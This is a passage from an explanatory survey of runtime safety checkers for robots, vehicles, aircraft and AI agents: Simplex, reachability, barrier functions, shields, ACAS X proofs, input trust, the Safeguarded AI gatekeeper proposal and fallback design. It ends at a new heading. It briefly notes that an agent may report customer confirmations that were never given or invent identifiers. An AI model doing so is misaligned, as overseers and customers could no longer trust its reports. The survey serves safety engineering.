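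*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. The paper is a research agenda, so it offers an architecture but no evidence of how well it works.

### Black-Box Simplex

Proving the fallback in advance is often the hardest part of Simplex. Mehmood and colleagues replaced that proof with a test during operation. Their checker always holds a stored list of commands, the backup plan, that it has already found to be safe. At each interval:

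1. The planner proposes one command.
2. A second program, which nobody has to verify, extends the proposal into a complete plan, such as "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until the car stops".
3. The checker simulates this plan. The plan passes if every state along the way is safe and the machine can repeat the last command safely for ever, as a parked car can keep its brakes on.
4. If the plan passes, the checker stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the simulation takes too long, the checker carries out the next command of the old plan.

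The machine follows only plans that have passed the check. If the checker is correct, the model is accurate and the machine starts with a safe plan, mistakes by the planner or the second program cannot cause a collision.

A checker that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the planner keeps control. The planner keeps control at every step if three conditions hold: it never proposes a command from which recovery is impossible, the second program finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

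They tested the design on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre. The second program used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly analysed how that system handles two aircraft, and nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation without the checker | Smallest separation with the checker |
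|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary. With 15, the aircraft circled one another as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this behavior. In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle. The checker rejected ten proposals, and every robot reached its target without a collision.

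The separation of 1,500.5 feet was only half a foot above the 1,500-foot limit, and the aircraft simulations relied on the assumption that the model was exact. Gusts or sensor errors could have brought the aircraft closer than the limit, though the limit is three times the 500 feet that counts as a near collision.

Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, one processor would need about 16 seconds to simulate a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. If the checker missed its deadlines, the aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but the planner would no longer control them.

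### Reachable sets

Simulating one trajectory is enough only if the checker has the machine's exact state and an exact model of its response. If the car's speed is between 19 and 21 m/s and its braking deceleration is between 5 and 6 m/s², it could stop anywhere from 30 to 44 metres ahead. A checker can calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the car could enter within a given time, and reject the proposal if the set includes a collision.

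Calculating the reachable set can be fast for linear systems. Mehmood and colleagues did it for seven robots, described by 28 variables, in about 1.5 milliseconds when the measured positions and speeds were uncertain, and in about 2 milliseconds with small disturbances at every step.

Nonlinear motion is harder to check because the true set of reachable states bends into a shape that is awkward to store. The program encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box, and calculates the next step from the whole box. Each step can therefore add states that the machine could never enter, which is called the wrapping effect. Eventually the box may overlap an obstacle that the car cannot reach, and the checker wrongly rejects the plan. Jäger and colleagues note that precise calculations for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to run during operation, so they did theirs in advance.

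In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues checked a planner's commands to a one-tenth-scale racing car, using an algorithm designed to meet real-time deadlines. Their checker calculates the set of positions the car could reach over a short period if it follows the planner's command, and the set an opponent could reach. If the car's set overlaps an obstacle or the opponent's set, a safety controller takes over. The checker works with any kind of planner because it considers only the effect of the planner's commands. But the calculation assumes that the opponent keeps its speed and direction, so an opponent that brakes or swerves could invalidate the result.

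The forecast also has to cover enough time. At 20 m/s, a one-second forecast covers about 20 metres, but the car in the braking example needs 40 metres to stop. A checker that used only this forecast would have the same weakness as one that tested only the next state. The checker can avoid this by extending the forecast until the fallback has stopped the car.

### Correcting a command with a barrier function

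Simplex replaces the planner's command entirely, so a slightly excessive acceleration can lead to an emergency stop. A control barrier function makes a smaller correction. It measures the remaining safety margin and limits how quickly the machine may use it up.

For the car, let s be the gap minus the stopping distance, s = gap − v²/(2b). If the car accelerates at a, then s changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). The barrier condition requires

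−v(1 + a/b) ≥ −αs

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The less room remains, the more slowly the car may use it. When s reaches zero, the condition permits only full braking. Solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ b(αs/v − 1)

Depending on α, the barrier function can intervene earlier but more gently than the Simplex checker. Suppose v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and α = 5 per second, and the planner again proposes 2 m/s². At a gap of 42 metres, s is 2 and the barrier function permits an acceleration of at most −2.5 m/s², so the car brakes at half strength. The Simplex checker with a 0.1-second interval would brake at full strength. At 45 metres, s is 5 and the barrier function reduces the acceleration to 1.25 m/s², while the Simplex checker would accept the proposal unchanged.

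When a machine with several controls has many permitted commands, the checker picks the one closest to the planner's proposal. Hobbs and colleagues usually measure closeness by the size of the difference between the two commands. If the controls enter the machine's equations linearly, finding this command is a standard optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. Otherwise, as Jäger and colleagues explain, it is hard to guarantee that the solver will finish in time.

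The solver may also find no permitted command, for example when one condition requires a car to brake for an obstacle and another forbids braking because a lorry is close behind. Near the boundary of the safe region, small changes in state can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited controls is still an open problem.

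An alternative is to blend the planner's command with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. This smooths the transition, but the two commands can cancel each other out. If the planner steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, their average may lead straight into it.

### Shields for Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use "shield" to mean a checker that protects the machine during this training. Many shields use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Unlike the methods above, these shields can account for how likely an accident is.

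In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot can drive on a dry floor, over a wet patch or down a steep ramp. On the ramp, it has a 20% chance of falling over, whatever it does. On the wet patch, it has a 10% chance of sliding onto the ramp. If it avoids these accidents, it returns to the dry floor.

A shield that rules out all falls works backwards from the danger. It first marks the ramp as unsafe because every action there could lead to a fall. It then marks the wet patch as unsafe because every action there could lead to the ramp. The dry floor remains safe because the robot can stay on it. The shield therefore blocks any action that could take the robot from the dry floor to the wet patch.

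A shield can instead limit the probability of a fall. For each state, it calculates the lowest achievable probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state:

p(state) = the minimum over all actions of Σ P(next state | state, action) × p(next state)

An unsafe state has p = 1. The risk of an action is the same sum for that action alone. Crossing the wet patch has a risk of 10% × 20% = 2%, and driving onto the ramp has a risk of 20%. With a limit of 5%, the shield permits crossing the wet patch but not driving onto the ramp.

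This limit applies to each decision separately. If the robot crosses the wet patch 35 times, the probability of at least one fall is about 51% (1 − 0.98^35), even though the shield accepted every crossing. To limit the risk for a whole shift to 10%, the shield has to add up the risks it has accepted, which allows five crossings at 2% each.

These calculations assume that the robot takes the safest actions after the one being checked, so a shield needs a fallback that takes those actions when the planner would not. ProbGuard instead assumes that an agent will behave as it did in recorded runs.

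The probabilities also have to be correct. If the robot slides off the wet patch three times as often as the model predicts, the risk of a crossing is 6%, and the shield allows actions that exceed its limit. Shields that rule out an event entirely are less sensitive to this error, because they depend only on which transitions are possible.

Building a shield can take a lot of computation, since a model with ten variables that each have 20 possible values has about 10^13 states. After that, the checker only has to look up whether it may accept an action.

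### What the ACAS X proofs found

A Markov decision process can also produce the planner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. Its designers gave a near collision a large penalty in their model. They also gave each advisory a small penalty, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them too often. From this model they calculated a table of scores, which ACAS X uses to pick the advisory with the best expected result. Choosing the best expected result does not rule out a near collision in a particular encounter.

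Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, studied when the advisories to pilots were certain to be safe. The advisory table defines 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional space, too many for a direct proof to be practical, so they derived a safe region for each advisory instead. A pilot who follows the advisory from any position and speed in that region cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft.

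The derivation resembles that of the braking rule. Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height, and one pilot receives an ACAS X advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity. That aircraft then reaches the required climb rate in about 3.1 seconds and is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The full model allows the pilot five seconds to react, which extends this to 10.6 seconds if the aircraft stays level during that time. The advisory is safe if the two aircraft will still be more than 500 feet apart horizontally then.

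Let r be the horizontal distance between the aircraft in feet, c their closing speed, h the other aircraft's height relative to the pilot's, and z(t) the height the pilot has gained after t seconds of the slowest permitted climb. The condition for a climb advisory is that, at every time t ≥ 0,

|r − ct| > 500 or h − z(t) < −100

The other aircraft must always be either far enough to the side or far enough below. The slowest climb is the worst case because a faster climb only takes the pilot higher.

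Jeannin and colleagues proved the result with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The theorem holds however often ACAS X changes its advisory, provided that each new advisory passes the test for its safe region. The pilot may choose any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory. The researchers first modeled head-on encounters and pilots who react immediately, then extended the model to delayed reactions and three dimensions.

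The researchers compared these regions with a core component of the ACAS X version of the time and found encounters in which the system gave an advisory outside its safe region. These encounters are counterexamples to the claim that obeying the advice always prevents a near collision. Some such advisories are still acceptable because a later advisory can correct them in time, so the researchers also derived regions that allow for corrections. These regions were particularly useful for judging preventive advisories, such as "do not climb", and revealed further unexpected behaviour.

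The proof treats every possible event alike, however improbable, so a counterexample does not show how likely the encounter is. The designers of ACAS X deliberately traded some safety for fewer interruptions. The proof shows where the conflicts are, but someone still has to decide which are faults and which are acceptable compromises.

The guarantee assumes that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed and that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the result. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021) instead treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. The model also assumes that pilots obey the system's instructions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, and air traffic control gave conflicting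 instructions.

A checker could use the safe regions to test advisories during flight, but it cannot try every value of the time t. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also give an explicit version of the regions, as inequalities the checker can evaluate directly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows that the safety proof for the original version carries over easily to the explicit one.

### Choosing between the methods

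Hobbs and colleagues describe the largest safe set that any controller could achieve, which control engineers call the viability kernel. A checker that used exactly this set would never reject an action that was safe under its model. Practical methods usually have to use a smaller set, so they reject some safe actions. The braking rule, for example, rejects an acceleration even if the car could easily steer around the obstacle.

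| Method | Main assumptions | Computing during operation | Main source of false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule | Worst-case braking, acceleration and interval are correct | A few sums | The worst case seldom happens |
| Simplex with a proved region | The model is accurate and the proved fallback works | Usually a short prediction and a lookup | The proved region is too small |
| Black-Box Simplex | The model is accurate and the first stored plan is safe | Simulation of a whole plan | The second program finds no safe plan, or time runs out |
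| Reachable sets | Limits on errors and on other vehicles' behaviour are correct | Low for linear systems, often too high for others | The calculated sets are too large |
| Barrier function | The function is valid and some command always satisfies it | An optimisation at each step | A cautious function changes safe commands |
| Shield | The model includes every possible transition, with correct probabilities if it limits risk | A lookup, after a large advance calculation | The model groups safe and unsafe states together |

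If a machine has few variables and its designers know its equations well, a formula or a proved region is probably the best choice, because checking it takes a short and predictable time. Black-Box Simplex suits machines with many variables better, if the designers can simulate them quickly and describe a state that stays safe, such as a parked car or a landed drone.

Looking further ahead usually increases safety but also causes more false rejections. Jäger and colleagues saw this with their delivery robot, and *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which presents software for building such checkers, reports the same for a simulated drone in a walled area. The drone stayed further from the walls when the checker examined more of its planned route.

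The same paper shows that the fallbacks of different checkers can conflict. Two simulated delivery robots each had one checker for collisions, one for leaving the permitted area and one for the battery, each with its own fallback. If a robot's battery is low and another robot is in the way, the battery fallback is to drive to the charging station, while the collision fallback is to wait. The researchers manually ranked collisions first, then the boundary, then the battery. This order does not guarantee that a robot that keeps waiting will reach the charger before its battery runs out.

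## Deciding which inputs the checker may trust

The braking rule uses a measured gap and speed, and the airline rule uses a boarding status from a database. Even a correct checker can accept unsafe actions when its inputs are wrong, so the builder has to decide where each input comes from and how much to trust it.

### Ranking the inputs

It helps to ask whether anyone knows how large a source's errors can be, and whether the planner, or an attacker who has misled it, can change what the source reports. The answers give a rough ranking, with the most trustworthy inputs first:

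| Input | Car | Airline agent | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Wheel speed, radar distance | The time on the checker's own clock | An error within a known range, or a broken sensor |
| Independently authenticated record | A signed map | A boarding record signed by the airport's system | The record is genuine but out of date |
| Tool report | A weather service's warning of ice | A partner airline's answer about a seat | The tool is wrong, or its answer contains an attacker's text |
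| Learned perception | A neural network's list of objects in a camera image | A language model's reading of a medical certificate | Errors whose rate testers know only on average |
| The planner's own statement | "The path ahead is clear" | "The customer has confirmed" | The same mistake that produced the unsafe proposal |

The order is not strict, since a dirty radar may be less reliable than a good camera network. The last row ranks lowest because the checker exists to catch the planner's mistakes. For example, an agent may report a confirmation the customer never gave or invent a customer identifier.

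A checker can still use a low-ranked input if that input can only make the verdict stricter. If the camera network reports a pedestrian that the radar missed, the car can brake, but if the network reports that an object on the radar is a cardboard box, the checker should ignore the report. The network's mistakes will then cause some false rejections, but they can't add false acceptances.

Notes that an agent keeps between conversations are another input that can go out of date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before it sends something valuable. How much checking a stored fact needs therefore depends on the action as well as the fact.

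Their formulas show the limits. Suppose the address has a 28% chance of being wrong, declining to ship costs £10, and a check that costs almost nothing is right 90% of the time. The chance that the address is wrong falls to 4.1% if the check confirms it and rises to 78% if the check contradicts it.

- For goods worth less than about £13, the agent should ship without checking, because shipping is the cheaper choice even if the check contradicts the address (78% of £13 is about £10).
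- Between £13 and about £240, it should check and follow the result.
- Above £240, it should decline without checking, because 4.1% of the value is more than £10 even after a confirmation.

A perfect check would remove the upper limit, so an agent that ships valuable goods needs a better source more than it needs extra checks of the same quality.

In tests on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools, a gate built on this calculation let no harmful action through. A policy of verifying every fact scored 23.7% on the same measure of harm, probably because some of the simulated checks gave wrong answers and some facts had no check. The gate had figures for how reliable each check was, which the builder of a real agent would have to estimate.

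### Allowing for a distance error of three metres

The car in the braking example travels at 20 m/s, checks its plan every 0.1 seconds and needs a gap of 42.8 metres before it may accelerate. Suppose its sensor can overstate the gap by up to 3 metres. The checker should subtract 3 metres from every reading, so it may allow the car to accelerate only if the measured gap is at least 45.8 metres. Without this correction, the car could accelerate at a reading of 42.8 metres and hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s.

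The checker must also allow for other errors. If the true speed may be 0.5 m/s above the measured speed, the car needs another 2.1 metres, for a total of 47.9 metres.

The 3 metres must also be the maximum error, not a typical one. At ten checks a second, the checker takes 36,000 readings an hour. If 0.1% of them are off by more than 3 metres, the margin is too small about 36 times an hour.

No practical margin helps when perception misses the obstacle. The checker then receives the distance to the next object that perception detected, perhaps a lorry 200 metres away. It subtracts 3 metres, compares 197 with 42.8 and accepts. It would still accept with a margin of 100 metres. A margin of 160 metres would make it reject, but would also forbid the car to accelerate on any road with a vehicle in sight. If perception reports an empty road, there is no distance to subtract a margin from.

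### The pedestrian in Arizona

Perception can also fail between these extremes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2. The label alternated between those two until 2.7 seconds before impact, when there was still time to act, then changed to bicycle, to unknown and back to bicycle.

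The software combined data from its sensors using a priority scheme that kept switching between them. As a result, it never predicted the pedestrian's path, although it had detected her in some form for several seconds.

A car with the speed and brakes from the braking example covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs 40 metres to stop. With 2.6 seconds left, it would still have had 52 metres, which is enough. A checker that tested only for something solid ahead could therefore have stopped such a car in time, while one that relied on the tracker's predicted paths would have missed the danger, as the planner did.

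### Where a checker gets its picture of the road

Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally from failures of this kind. They say that strong confidence in a critical component requires understanding why it works, and that nobody understands this for a large neural network. They therefore want the confidence to rest on simple checkers around the network.

A checker needs a model of the world to work out what a proposed action would do. This model can be divided into two parts. The domain model describes how things move, which people can write down as physics. The local model records what is around the machine at the moment. In a self-driving car, the local model usually comes from learned perception, which is the kind of component whose errors the checker was supposed to guard against.

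Some systems avoid the problem. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace needs only its position, which a conventional navigation system supplies. Designers can also change the task, for example by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track so it does not have to recognise other traffic.

A car on an ordinary road has no such option. If the checker uses the planner's local model, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that model, even if its calculations are flawless. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several well-known proposals, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles. If the checker builds its own model from a simple sensor without machine learning, engineers can vouch for the model, but it will be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, use automatic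 emergency braking as the example. It can trigger while the planner is already steering around the obstacle, it brakes hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough, and the stop may cause a collision from behind. It also covers few dangers. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current systems offer some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions.

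They propose using both kinds of checker in layers, much as nuclear power stations have a control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. Suppose the planner classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. An emergency brake would detect an unknown obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A middle layer with its own learned perception could detect the obstruction sooner and have the car change lanes. Nobody can give strong assurance for the middle layer, but the safety claim rests on the simple brake instead. The middle layer is meant to make abrupt stops rare enough for people to tolerate.

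This division of work is convincing, but the brake's coverage is still narrow. The layer that provides the assurance does not help with dangers that only learned perception can recognise, such as a car about to come out of a side road. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a set of simple checkers, each for a narrow situation such as motorway driving, with a selector that picks the right one. The selector would have to recognise the situation reliably, perhaps with machine learning, and they do not test the idea.

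### Second sensors and consistency checks

Giving the checker its own sensors reduces the chance that it misses the same things the planner misses. Radar, for instance, works in fog that is too thick for a camera. Even if both use the same camera, different perception software may help, especially if the checker's software only has to detect objects, not identify them.

It is hard to say how much diversity among components helps. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it generally makes systems more reliable, but warn against assuming that the components fail independently, because some situations are difficult for all of them. They point to an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise driverless taxi, which then dragged the person several yards. They doubt that any set of test cases would have included this situation.

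The checker also needs a rule for when two sensors disagree. Braking whenever either one reports an obstacle guards against one sensor missing it, but it also means braking for false alarms from either sensor.

Consistency checks compare each new reading with the value expected from earlier ones. If the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, the gap should shrink by 2 metres between checks. A jump from 45 metres to 200 is suspicious, and the checker can keep the obstacle in its model until it has good evidence that the road is clear. Bloomfield and Rushby propose building perception the same way, around a model that predicts the next sensor readings. If a car ahead vanished, such a system could infer that an unrecognised object, such as a white lorry against pale clouds, had come between them.

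These checks do not catch steady errors. A sensor that always reads 3 metres too long gives consistent readings, and an obstacle that perception never detected cannot disappear from its output.

### Statistical error bounds

Nobody can derive a learned component's maximum error from its design, so engineers measure its errors and try to calculate a bound from them. Conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

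Suppose engineers drive past 999 obstacles at surveyed distances and record how far perception overstates each gap. They sort these errors and find that the 990th smallest is 3 metres. Now the car meets a new obstacle. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 990, and so no more than 3 metres, is therefore at least 99%. In general, for n calibration cases and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the error at position

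⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The 99% guarantee depends on the new case being "of the same kind" as the calibration cases. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new one must be equally likely. If the engineers collected their cases in summer and the car now drives in snow, the 99% is no longer guaranteed. A thousand images from one drive are also a poor substitute for a thousand separate encounters, since neighbouring images show nearly the same scene.

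Even when the condition holds, the 99% is an average. If 1% of the driving is in fog, the overall figure could be 99% even if perception stayed within the margin 99.5% of the time in clear weather and only half the time in fog. A car that passes 1,000 obstacles would have about ten errors beyond the margin on average. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list.

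A missed obstacle counts as an infinite error in this scheme. If perception missed 2% of the obstacles in the calibration drives, the 990th error is infinite, so no margin gives 99%. If it missed 0.5%, the margin stays at 3 metres and the misses are among the 1% of failures that the bound permits.

The same ranking can test whether an input is unfamiliar. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes such detectors for airport images, driving and an underwater vehicle. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a score of how unfamiliar an image is. If fewer than 1% of the calibration images score as high as the new one, the detector raises an alarm.

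This limits false alarms to about 1% of familiar images, but at ten images a second that is still one every ten seconds, so a practical detector has to combine evidence over time. It does not limit missed alarms, because no calibration set contains a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. The network can also give a wrong answer for an image that looks ordinary. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes a broader version, in which a program calculates during operation a level of confidence that the assumptions behind a proof still hold. A drop in that confidence indicates that the guarantee may no longer apply, but does not identify what is wrong.

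### An aircraft that follows a painted line

Engineers combined several of these remedies in a project for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The task was to keep an aircraft on a runway while a neural network steered it along the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this task with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. An ordinary controller turns these two estimates into steering commands.

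In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to look for conditions in which an experimental Boeing network of this kind would fail. They found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centerline or left the runway. Retraining removed several of these failures, but not all.

Collins Aerospace and three partners put a checker around Boeing's system. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the design. Three conventional programs estimate the distance from the centreline without the network:

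- One adds up the velocity measured by GPS. The checker normally uses this estimate.
- One finds the painted line in the camera image by detecting edges. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- One adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. It serves when the other two are unavailable.

The checker uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft is heading, then commands it to keep normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct itself, which avoids needless stops on the runway. A fourth program tests whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, and the checker uses the result to decide when the aircraft may resume after an intervention. From formal specifications, a tool generated the parts that select an estimate and issue the command, and a proof that those parts are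 correct.

To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the checker intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These tests demonstrated the architecture, but Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed dangers or unnecessary stops, so they do not provide an error rate.

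The design also shows how hard it is to keep inputs independent. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, and names obscured centreline markings as one cause of drifting off the line. Obscured markings affect both the network and the edge detector, since they look for the same paint. They don't affect GPS directly, but small errors accumulate when a program adds up velocities, so an error of 0.05 m/s grows to 3 metres in a minute. The design corrects this drift by resetting the GPS position from the edge detector, and it starts the inertial estimate from either the detector or GPS. If the detector followed the wrong line on the ground, the mistake could spread to all three estimates. A builder could guard against this by refusing a reset when the GPS and detector positions differ by more than their known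 errors allow.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a checker that is simpler to verify than the network. They could for a runway, because software can find a painted line without machine learning, but nobody has comparable software for recognising pedestrians.

### How much of the world can a proof cover?

The runway checker needs a model of one aircraft and one line. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for very powerful AI systems. It combines a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model. Andrew Dickson has objected that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to be strong.

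A model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen, which strengthens the case for the proposal. The braking rule, for example, assumes only that the car can brake at 5 m/s² or more, and does not predict the grip of the road. Dalrymple's idea became the basis of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann extends this approach by proposing that models include uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. A specification could limit how much an action raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. During operation, a further check would compare observations with the model and report when they no longer fit. AI systems would do the laborious work of writing models and finding proofs, a small trusted program would check the proofs, and people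 would concentrate on the assumptions.

Dickson's objection is strongest where the possible harm depends on biology or on people. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, the verifier would need a model of everything it might do in a human body. A precise model will probably be wrong somewhere, and a model that allows for every effect nobody can rule out will make the verifier reject every molecule. Comparing observations with the model helps only if the first sign of a mismatch comes before the harm. Even simple machines are hard to model. The delivery robot in the previous section strayed much further from its path than its model allowed. Its engineers found a remedy that worked in tests, which is evidence that such gaps can be managed, but they discovered the gap by driving the robot.

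Bloomfield and Rushby side with the sceptics, though for a different reason. In the 2025 revision of their report, they call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative because they think learned components cannot yet be understood well enough to rule out faults. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they prefer to put external checks around each application. They accept that some of these checks will use AI, and ask that such checkers differ from the system they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable.

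ARIA originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". It has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so fast that building better tools for them made more sense than developing specialised systems. Under Ammann's thesis, ARIA moves £18 million from training AI models to these tools. The thesis also states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, for which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) invited proposals on 20 May.

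Dickson's objection has least force in that field, because a program follows exact rules that a model can capture in full, apart from hardware faults. ARIA does not give this as its reason, and its plans still include power grids, medical devices and robots that work near people. The strongest result the thesis cites is from an earlier DARPA programme. Verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs covered the software but not physical conditions such as the airflow around the helicopter.

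By May 2026, two years into the Safeguarded AI programme, its thesis reported no completed application of its own, so the programme had not yet produced evidence for either side. The programme is due to end in late 2027. For subjects such as epidemics and the climate, the thesis already suggests that verification may have to meet a more modest goal, showing that a model is consistent rather than correct.

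## Choosing what happens after a plan is rejected

Even a checker with reliable inputs only decides whether a proposal may go ahead. Its builder also has to decide what happens after a rejection. There are five basic responses, and a builder can combine them:

| Response | Condition for using it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Doing nothing is safe and stays safe until someone takes over | Leave the reservation unchanged |
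| Substitute a safe action | Designers know an action that works in every state where a rejection can occur | Brake |
| Return the reason and ask for a new plan | Waiting is safe, and the planner can make use of the reason | Tell the agent to identify the customer first |
| Ask a person | Someone with the right information can answer in time, even on the busiest day | Transfer the customer to staff |
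| Undo earlier steps | Each step has a reversing action that is still available and that the rules permit | Refund the payment and release the seat |

When its plan is rejected, an airline's AI agent might be told why and get two more attempts before it has to transfer the customer to staff. A self-driving car approaching an obstacle has to brake at once.

### When stopping is unsafe

A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying, for example by circling at a safe height. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs low, so the fallback also needs a way to land the aircraft.

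Stopping can also do damage in software. Suppose an agent charges a customer $400 for a new flight, and the checker rejects the call that issues the ticket. If the agent stops there, the customer has paid but has no ticket. The fallback should either finish the purchase in a permitted way or refund the money. But if the rules cap refunds at $100 without a manager's approval, the checker will block the refund too. Builders therefore have to test the fallback's actions against the rules before deployment.

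The agent could avoid the problem by holding the seat, having the checker test both remaining calls, and only then charging the card. If the checker rejects either call, the agent only has to release the hold. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so they should come as late as possible.

After a lost connection, the agent may not know whether a payment went through, and repeating the call may charge the customer twice. The fallback should first check the payment's status, or give each payment a unique number so that the payment system ignores repeats.

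### When too many machines ask for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks.

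A car waiting for an answer may be safe itself but still obstruct others. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier.

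Such a queue can grow quickly. If 20 operators each need a minute per request, they can easily handle 10 requests a minute, but if 200 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes. A builder therefore has to plan for the number of requests in an emergency, when one cause can make every machine send one at once.

Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo also announced an update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue by reducing requests, but it makes safety depend more on the cars' own decisions.

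People may also approve requests carelessly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can either ask the user before risky actions or let a learned classifier review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier matched or outperformed developers' approvals in red-team exercises, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it is a reason to ask people only in the few cases where they are likely to have information the checker lacks.

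### When the planner may take control back

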